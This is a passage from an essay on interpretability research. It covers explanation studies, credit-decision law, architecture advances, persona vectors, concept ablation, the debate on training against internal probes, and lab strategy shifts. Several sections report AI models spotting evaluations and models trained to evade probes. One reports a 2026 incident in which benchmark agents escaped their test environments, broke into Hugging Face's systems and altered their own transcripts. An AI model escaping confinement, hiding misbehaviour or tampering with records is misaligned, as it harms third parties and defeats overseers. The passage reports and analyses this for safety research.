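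*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of explanation. In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that had assessed both photographs and specifications. People who saw only the final recommendation followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. People who also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, along with written explanations, followed correct advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%).

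The advice was right in 75% of cases. If following correct advice and overriding wrong advice both count as good decisions, the extra information raised the share of good decisions from about 62% to 67%. But someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%. The explanations seem to have helped by making people more likely to follow an AI that was usually right. On these figures, the explanations would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation were more than about 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That might easily be true in medicine, for example when the AI wrongly recommends sending home a patient with cancer. The exact ratio is uncertain because each group had only about 60 people.

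People also misread the separate assessments. They took agreement between the photographs and the specifications as a sign that the advice was correct, although Mishra and colleagues had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the two agreed. Seeing the two disagree didn't change people's decisions.

Most of these participants were members of the public, and professionals may do better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each and asked them to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with added explanations that pointed out features dermatologists already look for. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

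This is encouraging, but the gain was equivalent to about half an image per dermatologist. The dermatologists also saw the explanations in a second round with the same images, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed another group that saw the images twice without explanations.

Explaining a diagnosis in familiar medical language may be risky. *Transparent AI* describes earlier research in which experts tended to trust explanations that agreed with their existing beliefs, while laypeople paid more attention to whether the explanation matched the model. A dermatologist might therefore accept a wrong diagnosis because the reasons sound like ones she would give.

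Reviews of clinical studies suggest that explanations play a modest role. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that doctors' existing attitudes to AI and the correctness of its advice had more consistent effects than explanations did. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies, and that good explanations were among the things that helped. But three of those 11 also reported signs of over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time.

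Experience with AI may also affect how often people accept its wrong recommendations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people sometimes gave a correct answer and then saw the AI recommend a wrong one with a written explanation. In these cases, people without experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience.

An adopter that mainly wants its staff to catch errors can therefore start with simpler measures that don't require them to understand how the model works. It could ask staff to record their own judgement before they see the model's output, show them how confident the model is, and flag cases unlike those in the training data.

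### Giving reasons to the people affected

The main laws on this subject require a lender or hospital to give accurate information about its decisions, which can be difficult with a complicated model. They don't require it to examine the model's weights or activations.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific, principal reasons a lender refused them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. It must name the factors that counted most, but it doesn't have to say how or why they counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

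The official commentary on the regulation describes a way to find these reasons for a points-based score. Suppose a lender awards points for payment history, income and time at the current address, and requires a total of 100. An applicant gets 20, 45 and 15 points, or 80 in total. People who only just pass get 45, 40 and 17 on average. She is 25 points behind them on payment history and 2 points behind on time at her address, but 5 points ahead on income. Payment history is therefore the main reason for the refusal.

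A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate how much each one mattered, using attribution methods that may disagree. Amodei's suggestion that the law rules out opaque models for mortgage decisions is a little too strong, because a lender may use one if it can reliably identify the real reasons for each refusal. Evidence from inside the model might help the lender check those reasons, but so might changing an applicant's details and running the model again.

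In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that EU data protection law gives people assessed this way a right to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving the customer a complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

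Anyone who can run the model can produce this kind of explanation, but it is easy to do badly. A model might refuse everyone who has either a recent missed payment or less than a year in their job. An applicant with both would still be refused if only one changed. A lender that tested one change at a time might therefore conclude that neither mattered, when either was enough for a refusal. To avoid this mistake, the lender would have to test combinations of changes or read the model's rule.

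The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for adopters to interpret its output and use it properly, and to supply instructions covering its accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires them to design it so that its overseers can understand its limits, override it, and stay aware of the temptation to accept whatever it recommends. The experiments suggest that explanations alone won't achieve this, and may strengthen the temptation. Under Article 86, people can ask an adopter for a clear explanation of the system's part in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. A bank could probably give this explanation without knowing what the model's individual neurons do.

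The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for all three articles. In May 2026, the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They did not explicitly postpone Article 86, but the right it gives depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which they did postpone. A borrower who is refused credit therefore probably can't use Article 86 before December 2027, though she can already use the right that the Court of Justice described if the decision was automated. Article 86 covers credit scoring and emergency triage but not most diagnostic devices, so a patient who wants to know why such a device missed her tumour will have to rely on other laws.

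## Using knowledge of a model's internals to change its training and architecture

A hospital that finds a fault in a model it has bought can usually only work around the fault or choose another model. The engineers who train models can change them, and advocates of interpretability say that understanding a model shows them what to change:

1. Examining a model's internals can show why it does something badly.
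2. Knowing the cause suggests a specific change to the model's design or training.
3. That change is better, or cheaper to find, than what engineers would have reached by trying things and measuring the results.
4. Therefore, understanding models helps engineers build better ones.

Premise 3 is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the interpretability research. Trial and error also has a strong record. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability to replace some of it, but they accept that most improvements to architecture still come from trial and error. They also report a finding that other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their ideas and seldom credit them with a change to training or architecture. The famous successes are therefore not typical of the field.

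### Pictures of filters

In 2012, an image network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Its first layer slid filters across each photograph, 4 pixels at a time. Each filter was a grid of weights, 11 pixels wide, that gave a high number wherever the image matched its pattern.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made pictures of what each part of a network responded to by tracing individual activations back to the pixels that caused them. The pictures showed that the first layer's filters responded to very fine and very coarse patterns but to few in between, and that the second layer had aliasing, which is false patterns caused by sampling too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus blamed the aliasing on the 4-pixel step between positions of the first layer's filters. To fix both problems, they reduced the filters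 to 7 pixels wide and the step to 2 pixels.

The network's top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label isn't among its five best guesses, fell to 16.5%, from 18.1% for Zeiler and Fergus's own copy of Krizhevsky's network. The visualizations may not account for the whole gain, because the new network also had denser connections in three later layers. Its 2-pixel step also applied each filter at about four times as many positions, so the network did more computation. Widening the three middle layers, which required no visualizations, reduced the error further, to 16.0%.

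The pictures made most of the search for better filters unnecessary. An engineer could have found the same filters without them by trying different widths and step sizes, since both are whole numbers. But training the network once took about 12 days on a single graphics card, so trying four widths with three step sizes would have taken 144 days on that card.

### How an induction head works

If a text mentions Harry Potter and the word "Harry" appears again several paragraphs later, a good predictor should expect "Potter" next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how transformers do this with two attention heads. For each token, an attention head scores the earlier tokens and copies information mainly from those with the highest scores.

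1. In an early layer, one head copies into each token's running list the identity of the token before it. The list for "Potter" now records that "Harry" came just before.
2. When the model reaches the second "Harry", a head in a later layer gives a high score to any token whose list records that "Harry" came before it. "Potter" gets a high score.
3. This second head, the induction head, copies "Potter" into the current list, which makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next.

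*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the job takes two layers because "Potter" and the second "Harry" have no information in common until the first head has run. The procedure also works on random strings of tokens, so it doesn't depend on the model having memorised the phrase.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads appeared early and quite suddenly, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, removing the heads took away much of this ability. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and they presented their conclusion as a hypothesis.

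### From induction heads to H3

Attention is expensive because it compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state-space model avoids this by keeping a memory of fixed size, which it updates at each token:

- xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ
- yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at token i, xᵢ is the memory, yᵢ is the output, and A, B, C and D are learned weights. These models needed little compute to process long texts but were worse than transformers at predicting language.

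In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason using two small exercises drawn from work on induction heads. In the induction exercise, a model reads a string of tokens and must recall the one that followed a special marker. In the recall exercise, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must give the number paired with a given letter. Two existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular event, or compare tokens from different places in the text.

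They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part holds the most recent tokens by shifting its memory by one place at each step, so that [a, b, c] becomes [0, a, b] and the newest token fills the empty place. Another part stores information for the rest of the text. H3 then multiplies the outputs of these parts by signals from other tokens, which lets it check whether two tokens match.

The exercises used two-layer models. For real text, Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer models and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

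| Design | Induction exercise | Recall exercise | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | |

H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer, which is good evidence that the diagnosis was right or close to it. But the practical gain looks smaller in the last column, where two ordinary attention layers are added. With those layers, Gated State Spaces also beat the transformer, and H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. An engineer could have tried adding the layers without knowing about induction heads. The exercises were also an imperfect guide, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both of them but slightly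 better on real text.

### Mamba's selective memory

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) traced the weakness of state-space models to their use of the same update at every token. Suppose a memory holds a single number, and at each token the model keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new input. After 20 more tokens, only about 12% (0.9²⁰) of the original value is left, mixed with the 20 later inputs. If the update could depend on the token, the model could store a token such as "Potter" in full and then leave the memory unchanged until it needed that token. Gu and Dao call this selection.

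Gu and Dao tested selection on an exercise in which a model must repeat certain tokens scattered irregularly among filler. It raised the accuracy of a basic state-space model from 18.3% to 97.0%. On an induction exercise, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and was still perfect on sequences of a million. None of the other models stayed accurate beyond about twice their training length, although Gu and Dao didn't have enough memory to test the ones with attention past 16,384 tokens. On ordinary language, a Mamba model with about 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size.

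Gu and Dao give induction heads as one source of their intuition, and Orgad and colleagues say that induction heads directly influenced this design. However, the scattered-token exercise adapts an older test of memory in recurrent networks, which also process text one token at a time. Those networks already had gates that control how much to remember, and Gu and Dao discuss the connection. Others had also tried limited forms of selection in state-space models. The main obstacle was speed, because the fast way to train these models required the same update at every token. Gu and Dao solved this by writing a new algorithm suited to graphics chips.

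So someone could well have arrived at selection from the older networks. The research on induction heads provided a small, cheap test that a good language model ought to pass. Engineers still rely on trial and error, but they can reject a design that fails the test in a two-layer model before they spend money training a large one.

### Tokens with stray activations

Potts also credits interpretability with register tokens, an improvement to vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues noticed that a small share of patches, often in plain areas such as sky, had activations around ten times larger than the rest. Probes showed that these tokens held less information than usual about their own patch and more about the whole image. The team hypothesized that the models had learned during training to store information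 about the whole image in uninformative patches. They added a few blank tokens, called registers, that matched no part of the image and that the model discarded at the end. The patches no longer had unusually large activations, and the model's attention maps became much cleaner.

Trial and error might well have failed here. Registers made little difference to ordinary classification scores, so an engineer who tried blank tokens and checked only those scores would have had little reason to keep them. They helped more with tasks that use the patches themselves, such as locating an object.

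Many attention heads in language models put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is. A head's attention across tokens must add up to 1, so it has to put that attention somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team added a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a head's output, so that the head can contribute almost nothing. The gate improved performance, made training more stable and greatly reduced the attention on the first token.

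The Qwen team compared about 30 ways of adding gates and then analysed why the best one worked, so most of the understanding came after the improvement. Potts would probably still count this work as a success for interpretability, because he includes informal analysis in the term and says that all major innovations come from extensive study of how networks learn and behave. His claim is hard to dispute under such a broad definition, because few engineers change a network without studying anything. But the claim gives much less support to the specialised tools, such as sparse autoencoders, that most people have in mind when they argue for funding the field.

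### The arithmetic of persona vectors

Engineers can also use knowledge of a model's internals to control what it learns without changing its architecture. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. The three main examples are evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and a tendency to make things up.

The method starts from a written description of the trait. An AI model uses the description to write some instructions that call for sycophancy and others that forbid it. The model under study then answers the same questions under both sets of instructions, and the researchers average its activations at one layer over each set of answers. The persona vector is the difference:

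v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

With lists of only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it, so v is (2, −1). To steer the model, an engineer adds a multiple of v to each activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

If h is (2, 2), then α = 0.5 gives (3, 1.5), which should make the answer more sycophantic, and α = −0.5 gives (1, 2.5), which should make it less so. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers repeat this at different layers and keep the vector that steers most strongly.

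The same vector can measure a trait. Multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v, adding the results and dividing by the length of v gives the activation's projection, which is how far it extends in the trait's direction. The method uses projections to flag training data. Suppose a company wants to train a model on transcripts from its customer service staff. It compares the projection of each transcript with that of the model's own answer to the same customer. If the transcripts average 2.1 on the sycophancy vector and the model's answers average 0.4, training on the transcripts will probably make the model more sycophantic. The company can then remove the transcripts with the largest differences. Anthropic tried this on real conversations and found some problem examples that a language model judge had missed.

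An engineer can prevent a trait by adding its vector to the model's activations during training. Suppose the transcripts would push the activations 3 units in the sycophantic direction. If the engineer supplies those 3 units throughout training, the weights don't have to change to produce them. When she stops adding the vector after training, the model doesn't have the shift. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. Subtracting the vector from the finished model also reduced the traits, but it made the model less capable, while adding the vector during training had little effect on a test of general knowledge.

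An engineer could instead train a model on the transcripts, test it for sycophancy, and start again if it was too sycophantic. Using the vector to predict the problem beforehand saves the cost of a failed training run. But the method needs a description of the trait, so someone has to think of checking for sycophancy first.

### Removing a concept during training

Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by recommending self-harm. This is called emergent misalignment. Developers can add examples of good behaviour to the training data to correct this, but only after they notice the problem.

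Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, leave the data alone and delete the unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. They first look for directions that the bad solution relies on, such as ones related to misalignment. If d is one of these directions, scaled to have length 1, they replace each activation h with:

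h′ = h − (h · d)d

For example, if d is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then h · d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2d from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d. Preventive steering adds the unwanted direction instead of deleting it, but for the same purpose. With either method, learning to use that direction doesn't reduce the error, so training has to reduce it in some other way.

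The method cut misaligned responses by a factor of ten without making the model worse at the task in the training data. Casademunt and colleagues report that it can also reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut that is present in every training example. If every example fits both the right rule and the wrong one, as the pneumonia records fitted the asthma rule, collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help, but a person who can recognise the wrong rule inside the model has information that isn't in the data.

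The method doesn't always work. An earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), reports that the method completely removed a gender shortcut. In a harder task, the model saw two multiple-choice questions at once and had to learn which one to answer. The method succeeded in 10 of 16 cases on this task, even though the researchers knew which question was the right one. A developer with a real dataset may not know which concepts are unwanted, and could delete one that the model needs.

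### Rewarding a model from its own activations

Much of the training that turns a model into an assistant uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring arithmetic is easy, but scoring three pages about a medieval king is slow and expensive because somebody has to pick out each factual claim and look it up.

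In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to compute the reward for training Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and a second estimates how likely each claim is to be false. When the estimate is high, the model sees the claim again in a separate context and chooses whether to keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more probes score withdrawals and corrections, and those scores become the reward. The team trained the probes on examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, labeled using web search.

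The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues attribute about 10 percentage points of this reduction to the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with. About 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from corrections fixing the claims they targeted.

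The trained model without the probes therefore had only about 10% fewer hallucinations. The original model, with the probes and inserted corrections but no new training, already had roughly 31% fewer. So roughly half of the headline reduction comes from monitoring the model while it writes, and the rest from using its internals as a reward.

The probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so they provided no information that Gemini couldn't have provided, but they made scoring each correction about 90 times cheaper. Gemini could have supplied every reward, but developers have limited budgets, so a saving this large may decide whether anyone does this kind of training at all. This result supports the second half of premise 3, that looking inside can be cheaper, more than the first half.

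### AxBench and the ordinary alternatives

Researchers often compare new interpretability methods with other interpretability methods. AxBench (Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that also includes prompting and fine-tuning. In its steering test, a model must work a given concept into its answers while still writing fluently and doing what the user asked. Orgad and colleagues note that prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at this. Asking for the concept in the prompt did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did poorly.

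One reason may be that people label features by what activates them, which doesn't determine what the features cause. In a 2026 post in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features in a Claude model that both seemed to represent green. When they suppressed one of them and asked for the colour of grass, the answer changed from green to red. Suppressing the other didn't affect that answer, but it changed the model's answer when they asked for the numerical code for green on a web page. They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change a particular answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would score 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given examples of what activated each feature, and 0.355 when given more information, including which later features each one influenced.

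AxBench's results seriously weaken the case for steering as a way to control a finished model's style or subject, but they are less of a problem for the training methods. AxBench also tested how well methods could detect a concept, and one of the best was taking the difference between two averages, which is how persona vectors are calculated. Its results therefore support using persona vectors to flag training data more than using them to steer. Some interventions also can't be done with a prompt. Asking a model to ignore its suspicion that it is being tested would confirm the suspicion, which is why Anthropic directly suppressed Sonnet 4.5's representation of that suspicion.

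Still, AxBench sets the right standard. A company that wants a less sycophantic model already knows how to edit the model's training data, rewrite its instructions or reward better answers. Preventive steering should have to work better than a competent attempt at those methods, not just better than leaving the model untreated.

### The test-set comparison

Developers who train a classifier hold back some examples as a test set. If they trained on those examples too, a high score would no longer show that the classifier could handle new ones. Amodei thinks interpretability should serve as the test set in making models safe, with ordinary training methods as the training set, so that it gives an independent check on whether those methods worked. He therefore thinks developers should be very hesitant to train models planned for release directly on what interpretability tools measure, and shouldn't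 consult the tools too often while they adjust the training.

The second consequence applies even if training uses no internal measurements. Suppose a check wrongly passes 10% of faulty models, and a developer whose model fails keeps changing the training slightly and checking again until a model passes. If none of the changes fixes the fault and the results are independent, the chance that a faulty model passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though the check catches 90% of faulty models on a single attempt.

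Others put the first consequence more strongly. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Mowshowitz has called training on internals "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes agrees with them about straightforward versions of this training for language models, and defends only a design in which the reward can't directly change the part of the system that the interpretability tool reads.

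*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by one of the researchers behind concept ablation, replies that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what people want. Developers already both train and test models on behaviour, and the essay finds no reason in principle to treat internals differently. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may be much easier to specify using internals. The essay also questions whether there is much of a test set to protect. It describes the internal evidence in Anthropic's system cards as experimental and says that no decision depends on it.

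The essay also distinguishes between methods that people group together as "forbidden". It treats repeatedly retraining a probe during training as the most worrying, because this might produce a model that no probe can read. A fixed probe is less worrying, since researchers could probably train a new one afterwards. Concept ablation looks safer still, because it only has to shift the model toward the better of two solutions that both fit the data, and the model can do its task perfectly well with that solution. The essay presents these views as guesses and calls for experiments to check them.

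In the discussion below the essay, one critic accepts that these are empirical questions but doubts that companies will wait for the answers. The critic expects developers to use any technique that seems to stop models from cheating unless someone has already proved that it spoils their checks, and thinks they should use it only once someone has proved that it doesn't. This is a fair prediction about companies under commercial pressure, but it supports doing the research soon, in the open and on small models, at least as much as it supports leaving the subject alone.

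The most important factor seems to be whether the result can be checked another way. Hallucinations can be checked without examining the model's activations, since anyone can look up a date. If Goodfire's training had only made its probes unreliable without reducing hallucinations, a judge with web search could have found out. Hidden deception can't be looked up. If a developer trained on a deception probe and the probe then found no deception, the developer wouldn't know whether the deception was gone or the probe had stopped working. Amodei's rule should therefore be strictest for deception, and a developer who breaks it even there should keep at least one different kind of internal check entirely out of training.

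### Whether better understanding speeds up capabilities

If knowing how models work helps engineers build better ones, it may also help them build dangerous ones sooner. Orgad and colleagues note that some safety researchers treat performance gains as a dual-use problem for this reason, though they themselves would count them as a benefit of the field. H3 is an awkward example for people who study interpretability for safety. Olsson and colleagues gave safety as their reason for studying the insides of transformers, and within a year another team had used their findings to design H3, a competing architecture that needs less compute.

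This objection and the argument at the start of the section both depend on the premise that engineers would not soon have found selection without research on induction heads. If they would have found it by way of the older recurrent networks, that research did little to speed up AI and deserves little credit for Mamba. Someone who cites Mamba as a triumph of interpretability therefore can't dismiss the worry about capabilities. The evidence on H3 and Mamba suggests that the research had a modest effect, which somewhat weakens both the argument and the objection.

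The training methods also raise this issue, because anyone with a model's weights can change the sign of α and make the model more sycophantic or more malicious. A method that targets one kind of behaviour may also improve both safety and commercial value. For example, a model that invents fewer facts is better for the public and easier to sell, and the essay on training with internals describes preventing cheating as progress in both safety and capabilities.

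Critics have worried that Goodfire would sell such methods to the leading AI companies. The essay's author doubts that this is its main plan, since there are only about five possible customers and each could probably reproduce the work for less than Goodfire would need to charge. If so, keeping a discovery secret would preserve an advantage only until a well-funded competitor repeated the work. For Zeiler and Fergus's filters, that might have taken a few months with one graphics card, and far less with several.

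## What interpretability research should aim for

Researchers who agree on every result so far can still disagree about what to work on next. Some may want to understand how a whole network works, while others only want to know whether it is deceptive. This disagreement became public in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing the first goal.

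### A complete account of a network

Chris Olah set out to understand all of a network's pieces, beginning with image models. Amodei describes an early success, a neuron that detects cars partly by using the output of neurons that detect wheels lower in the picture. A complete account would explain every part of a network in this way, and how the parts work together.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks people have exaggerated this programme's failure. Gao (2025) argues in *an ambitious vision for interpretability* that one reason to want full understanding is that it helps when several explanations fit a model's behaviour equally well. The UK's AI Security Institute had this problem when it couldn't tell whether newer Claude models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests. Gao also sees steady progress towards circuits that are simpler and pass stricter tests of faithfulness,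 including OpenAI's work on models trained with most of their weights at zero.

Success is harder to define. Researchers can replace parts of a network with their description of those parts and check that the network still works, as Nanda and colleagues did with the addition network. This tests whether the description is right, but not whether anybody understands it. A commenter under Gao's post objects that no person could ever answer every question about a large model, because the model has absorbed so much of the world's detail. The commenter also considers a weaker standard, that a person could answer any particular question given enough time. This is at least testable, since somebody could pick questions at random and see how many the researchers get right.

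One ambitious aim is to calculate how often a model would fail catastrophically by studying the algorithm it has learned. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan for this from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two unrelated conditions hold, and each holds for 1 input in 10,000. The model then misbehaves on 1 input in 100 million, and a run of 10,000 tests has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the problem. Someone who had found both conditions inside the model could multiply their frequencies and get the right rate without seeing a failure. If the conditions tended to occur together, multiplying would give too low a rate, so the method also needs a good description of the inputs. Researchers could check their estimates on failures that are common enough to count. The method is still only a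 plan, and large models contain far more than two conditions.

### What sparse autoencoders did badly

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course. One reason was its experience with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of its time in 2024. The team hoped these would turn any activation into a list of things a person could understand. It judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a small number of features.

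A hypothetical example shows why this taught the team so little. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 with its own activations, 3.2 with the autoencoder's reconstructions of them, and 7.0 with the activations deleted. The autoencoder has recovered 3.8 of the 4.0 points lost by deletion, or 95%. The missing 5% might be noise, or it might include the one computation a safety researcher cares about, and an improved autoencoder that recovers 96% wouldn't settle which.

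The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe, presumably because it would be less likely to learn quirks of the training examples. In a test reported in March 2025, the classifiers had to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from training. The ordinary probes did better. Results were also poor on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. The team mentions one partial exception, a study in which autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though not in English-only text.

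Anthropic tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that subtracting the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user worked. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

The autoencoders did turn up things that nobody had thought to look for, such as features for whether a model knows about a person, and a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Nanda concludes that they are useful for generating hypotheses, but that simple probes and steering usually work better once a researcher knows which concept she wants. So the results are a stronger argument against using autoencoders for everything than against using them at all. The team cut back its research on them because it thought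 the field was putting too much into them.

### Proxy tasks

Nanda's team now starts from a real goal that it can't yet test, which it calls a North Star. One example is stopping future models from recognising that they are being tested. The team then picks a proxy task that it can measure on today's models and that should show whether the research is getting closer to the goal. For instance, it might suppress test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 and measure the model's behaviour again. The team considers a proxy good enough if success at it would change the researchers' minds about their progress.

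Proxies can fail badly. A lie detector that reacts only to a thought like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every model that lies carefully. Nanda's team also sees a flaw in the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, because obviously suspicious training documents helped the investigators, and a real model's training data might contain no such documents.

A proxy task can also test understanding directly. A researcher who thinks she knows how a model works can predict what an intervention will do and then try it. To imitate the problem of studying a system much cleverer than people, the team suggests forbidding researchers to read the model's answers and allowing only a weaker model to see them. The team still makes room for curiosity, but tries to stop after about two weeks and ask whether the work has produced anything a task can confirm. It also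 tries the simplest method first, which may just be reading what the model wrote.

The team's overall goal is a good transition to AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Nobody can measure in advance how well that transition will go, so the team can only judge its progress by one proxy at a time.

### Insight that changes a decision

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if its findings about a model guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. That goal can be safety or something else, such as making a model more accurate or helping a doctor know when to overrule it. An action counts only if people wouldn't have taken it without those findings.

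Interpretability research can be graded on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action. "This could help make AI safer" is barely concrete, while "remove these 200 transcripts from the training data" is very concrete. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. The transcript recommendation would have no validation until someone trained the model with and without the transcripts and compared the results.

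Research that scores low can still be valuable. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues described part of each transformer layer as a memory that returns stored content when the input matches a stored pattern. Orgad and colleagues put this work low on both scales because it made no specific recommendation. Other researchers then used the idea to design and test ways of editing single facts in a model, which puts the later work high on both scales. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer, so even researchers who had chosen this aim often missed it.

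Checking whether people would have acted the same way without the interpretability work is the hardest part. Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of activations in a safety audit as concrete and validated work, but nobody outside the company knows whether using them affected the decision to release the model.

### Why Anthropic's team moved too

On 3 December 2026, a year after Google DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, mainly monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic science on how models think and generalise from their training.

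Lindsey stresses what safety work now needs rather than what interpretability tools have failed to do, which was the emphasis of DeepMind's team in discussing its own tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading the reasoning it does write out may catch less. To explain incidents like the break-ins, investigators also often have to work out what the model was thinking when it acted.

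An incident at OpenAI shows how little evidence investigators may have. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on site with about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found successful small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

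Better tools might not have helped, since Google DeepMind's team had warned that most existing techniques struggle with long tasks in complicated environments. But success here would be fairly easy to recognise. A monitor works if it catches misbehaviour that a reader of the transcript misses, without raising too many false alarms. An explanation of an incident is probably right if the behaviour stops when researchers replay the incident with only the supposed cause removed.

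### Curiosity

David Bau, whose laboratory studies the insides of language models, answered Nanda at a conference workshop in December 2025 with a story about glass. Around 1600, craftsmen in Venice were doing useful work grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1609, Galileo improved on a new Dutch invention, the spyglass, and showed Venice's senators that it could reveal ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the spyglass at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter.

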